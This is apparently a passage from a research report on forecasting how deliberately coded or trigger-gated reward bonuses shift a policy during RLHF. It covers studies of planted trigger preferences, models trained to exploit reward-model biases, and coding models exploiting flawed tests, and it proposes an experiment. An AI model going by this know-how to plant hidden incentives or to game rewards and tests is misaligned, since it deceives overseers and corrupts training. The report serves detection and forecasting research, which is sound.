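Prime Intellect also says the visible and hidden rewards compete. A keyword that makes an instruction harder to follow should therefore spread more slowly than one that fits anywhere. For rare behaviors, the forecast should be much lower in short runs but only slightly lower in long ones, unless the behavior also makes answers worse.

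### Rewards that weaken as answers change

Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward model's preference for each feature by finding the weighted sum of features that best fits the model's scores on a set of answers. The same reward model can have different weights on a different set of answers.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 points per token up to 200 tokens and nothing after that. Among answers of around 100 tokens, it strongly prefers longer ones. Once training has pushed most answers past 200 tokens, that preference disappears and answers should stop growing. A coded bonus of 0.001 points per token with no limit would keep rewarding longer answers. Likewise, a coded bonus for recommending a product adds as much reward for the last recommendation in a training run as for the first.

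New comparisons collected during training may also correct a learned bias, but they would leave a coded bonus unchanged.

Coded bonuses can produce fast growth. In five of the six runs in which Wang, Hao and colleagues saw a takeoff, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. But they had no learned bias of the same size to compare with. A learned bias also doesn't always fade, since the WebGPT policy went on to write answers longer than any it had produced in training. This objection is therefore a reason to forecast a larger effect from deliberate bonuses, mainly in long runs.

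### Bonuses tied to a trigger

Someone hiding a bonus might apply it only when a prompt contains a certain marker. Chen and colleagues planted such a preference. The reward model learned it clearly, but the policy hardly changed.

Part of the explanation is that a rare trigger gives the model few chances to earn the bonus. If 1% of prompts contain the trigger, the behavior could earn the bonus in 6,144 of a run's 614,400 answers. If the model initially shows the behavior 1% of the time, only about 61 of those answers would earn it.

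The measurement may also have missed some learning, because it counted only the difference the marker made. If training had raised the string's probability equally with and without the marker, the result would have been zero. Some models showed a clear shift, while others were indistinguishable from models trained without the documents.

A common trigger works better, but the behavior spreads beyond it. When Wang, Wu and colleagues favored longer answers only for questions beginning with "How", answers to other questions also grew longer, by more than half as much as the answers to "How" questions.

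Spillover can extend beyond a single behavior to a general aim. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit known biases in reward models, and tests outside the training distribution indicated that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general. The result shows that such generalization is possible, but it doesn't show that a small bonus would cause it.

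The forecast of a bonus's effect should be lower if its trigger is rare than if the bonus applies to every prompt. If the trigger is common, the forecast should include some change in answers that never earned the bonus.

### Forecasting from the base policy's answers

A developer can estimate a bonus's effect before training instead of relying on analogies. The reweighting formula gives a direct method:

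1. Draw many answers to each prompt from the base policy.
2. Score them with the complete reward, including the planned bonus.
3. Give each answer a weight of exp(r/β).
4. Divide the total weight of the answers with the feature by the total weight of all answers.

The result is the predicted share at the optimum for that prompt. Averaging these shares over prompts gives the overall forecast. Repeating the calculation without the bonus shows how much of the change the bonus causes.

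The method fails when a few answers hold nearly all the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give a similarly precise estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s and, for simplicity, a mean of zero. The average weight is then exp(s²/(2β²)), and the average squared weight is exp(2s²/β²). With N answers, the effective sample size is therefore about

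N · exp(−s²/β²)

If s is 2.5β, then s²/β² is 6.25, and 10,000 answers are worth about 19.

| Standard deviation of rewards | KL divergence at the optimum | What 10,000 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 nats | 3,679 |
| 2β | 2 nats | 183 |
| 2.5β | 3.1 nats | 19 |
| 3β | 4.5 nats | 1.2 |

With 19 effective samples, a forecast of 39% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. At a β of 0.04, the effective sample size falls this low even when rewards vary by only 0.1 points. If rewards are normally distributed, it shrinks by a factor of e² for every nat of KL divergence. Forecasting with the same precision for a run that ends at 10 nats would take about 9 billion answers to each prompt.

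The effective sample size calculated from the actual weights can also make the forecast look more reliable than it is, because the weights are more even when the sample misses the highest-scoring answers.

Best-of-n makes better use of the same answers than exponential weighting does, because no answer's weight can exceed n times the average. With N answers, its effective sample size is N(2n − 1)/n². Best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from the base policy, and 10,000 answers then give an effective sample size of about 310, compared with 19 for exponential weights at a similar divergence.

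Best-of-n is the more practical way to test which direction RLHF will shift a behavior, but it estimates the size of the shift poorly. In the product example, if the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, best-of-64 raises recommendations to about 28%, while the optimum at a β of 0.04 is 39%.

A developer who has already trained a model on the same reward without the bonus can use a third method, which multiplies that model's odds of the behavior by exp(b/β), where b is the size of the bonus. This avoids sampling extremely rare answers, because the earlier training has already shifted the model toward high-reward answers. If the existing model recommends the product in 3% of its answers to a prompt, a bonus of 0.1 should raise this to about 27%. If training stopped early and resembled the optimum for a β of 0.22, the forecast would be 4.6%, so the method depends heavily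 on knowing how far training will go.

### Forecasts compared with trained models

No published study seems to have reweighted a base policy's answers this way and compared the forecast with a policy trained on the same reward, though several come close.

The reward gaps that Shapira and colleagues measured predicted whether best-of-n would increase or decrease agreement with mistaken users. But they reported the PPO model's agreement for all prompts combined, so that result doesn't show whether the gaps predicted on which prompts PPO would increase agreement.

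The most extensive comparison concerns timing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 GRPO runs, with two sizes of Qwen3, in which the models could pass coding problems by exploiting a flaw in the tests. They defined the onset of the exploit as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers used it.

A higher initial rate of exploits didn't always lead to an earlier onset. The order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt also mattered. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks, for each prompt, the shares of correct answers, exploits and everything else. At each step, it draws answers from these shares and changes the log-odds on every prompt according to which answers scored above their group's average. The simulator also includes a form of spillover, since an exploit on one prompt can make exploits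 on others more likely.

They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset in eight new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the setups was 0.85. When they used five real runs of each setup to predict the median of five others, the error was 23.5% and the correlation 0.67. Repeated runs therefore differ so much that even five of them give only a rough estimate of the median.

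The simulator also helped choose the order of training prompts. Four orders chosen this way delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones.

These results are encouraging, but they don't transfer easily to small bonuses. An exploit earned as many points as a real solution, and the simulator already had data from runs in which models learned it. The new setups also used prompts from the same pool. If a behavior never appears in the initial samples, the simulator assigns it a small positive probability chosen by hand, so the forecast for a very rare behavior can depend on that choice.

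EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would produce exploits while they were still very rare. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on exploits and saved copies of the model during training. They started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. For the first saved copy, they estimated three exploits per billion answers, but ordinary sampling gave about three per 10,000, a rate 100,000 times higher. Late in training, the estimated rate exceeded 100%.

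The method missed how exploits first arose because it started from reasoning about how to exploit a test, and most early exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned exploiting one. A forecast for a planted behavior could fail the same way. For example, someone might search for explicit recommendations of a product, but the model might first mention the product in an illustration.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few saved copies perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit type later exceeded 10% of answers from ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy test. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits, and the experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

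*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* found a different form of the sample-size problem when it evaluated new policies by reweighting another policy's recorded games. For every policy confirmed to be cheating, the records contained too few similar games for the method to work. That failure can signal that a policy has changed, but it doesn't show how much cheating to expect.

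### What the evidence can predict

The grades below describe how well the existing evidence would let someone predict the effect of a small deliberate bonus.

| Prediction | Grade | Main evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Good, if the behavior appears in training | The sign of the reward gap predicted the direction of best-of-n for Shapira and colleagues | Whether gaps predict the direction of PPO or GRPO on each prompt |
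| Ranking among features | Weak | Annotators preferred length and markdown equally, but DPO mainly increased length | Ranking by reward gap and base rate together |
| Size | Poor | Length penalties and the planted strings of Chen and colleagues had far less effect than the optimum predicts | Accidental and coded rewards with equal gaps |
| Time of onset | Poor from the base rate alone, good with reference runs | Deng and colleagues predicted onset for new setups | Onset for a small bonus |
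| Spillover | Fair for whether it occurs, poor for how far | Reversed labels for "How" questions also lengthened other answers | Whether an accident's spillover predicts a coded bonus's |

The low grade for size partly reflects missing data. A fair test of the formulas needs the reward gap in points, β, the base rate and the KL divergence the policy reached. Reports of accidental correlations nearly always omit at least one of these. OpenAI's account of the goblins, for example, gives none.

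The size of the bonus can also affect when the behavior starts, as it did for the phrase that Wang, Hao and colleagues rewarded. An accidental correlation has only one reward size, so it can't show how a different size would change when the behavior starts.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing comparison is between an accidental reward and a coded bonus with the same reward gap and base rate. Researchers could start with preference data in which a harmless feature, such as a closing offer of further help, happens to accompany better answers. They would train one reward model on the original data and another on data balanced so that answers with the feature win as often as they lose. They would then score the same base-policy answers with both models and calculate d, the amount by which the reward gap between answers with and without the feature is larger under the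 first model.

They would then train the same base policy with three rewards:

- The accidental reward is the original reward model's score.
- The deliberate reward is the balanced model's score plus a coded bonus of d for the feature.
- The control is the balanced model's score alone.

Before training, the researchers would have to check that the two reward models' scores have a similar spread and track quality about equally well. A difference in spread would have the same effect as a change in β.

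Mixing the two models' scores would produce smaller accidental gaps. With a β of 0.04, gaps of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.1 points would cover the range from weak to strong. Fine-tuning on a few examples could create two versions of the base policy, one with the feature in 0.5% of its answers and the other in 10%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should be turned off because it could hide the effect of the gap's size.

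Three sizes, two base rates and two kinds of reward make 12 combinations, and a control for each base rate brings the total to 14. If the final log-odds varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 16 runs of each, or 224 runs in all. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for 325 runs of small models, so at the same average time per run, this experiment would take about 6,200 GPU hours. That is expensive, but a large laboratory could easily afford it.

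The researchers should record their forecasts from both exponential weights and best-of-n before training. During training, they should measure the feature's frequency, the KL divergence and the reward gap on the policy's current answers. They could measure spillover on separate prompts where the feature never earned extra reward.

If accidental rewards and deliberate bonuses produced the same growth at every size and base rate, measurements of accidental rewards would predict the effects of deliberate bonuses well. If the accidental reward had a larger effect, this might be because its size varies between answers or because it also favors other features. Further runs could separate these explanations by making the deliberate bonus vary by the same amount. If the two had similar effects at first but only the deliberate bonus kept working late in training, forecasts based on accidental rewards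 would be too low for long runs.
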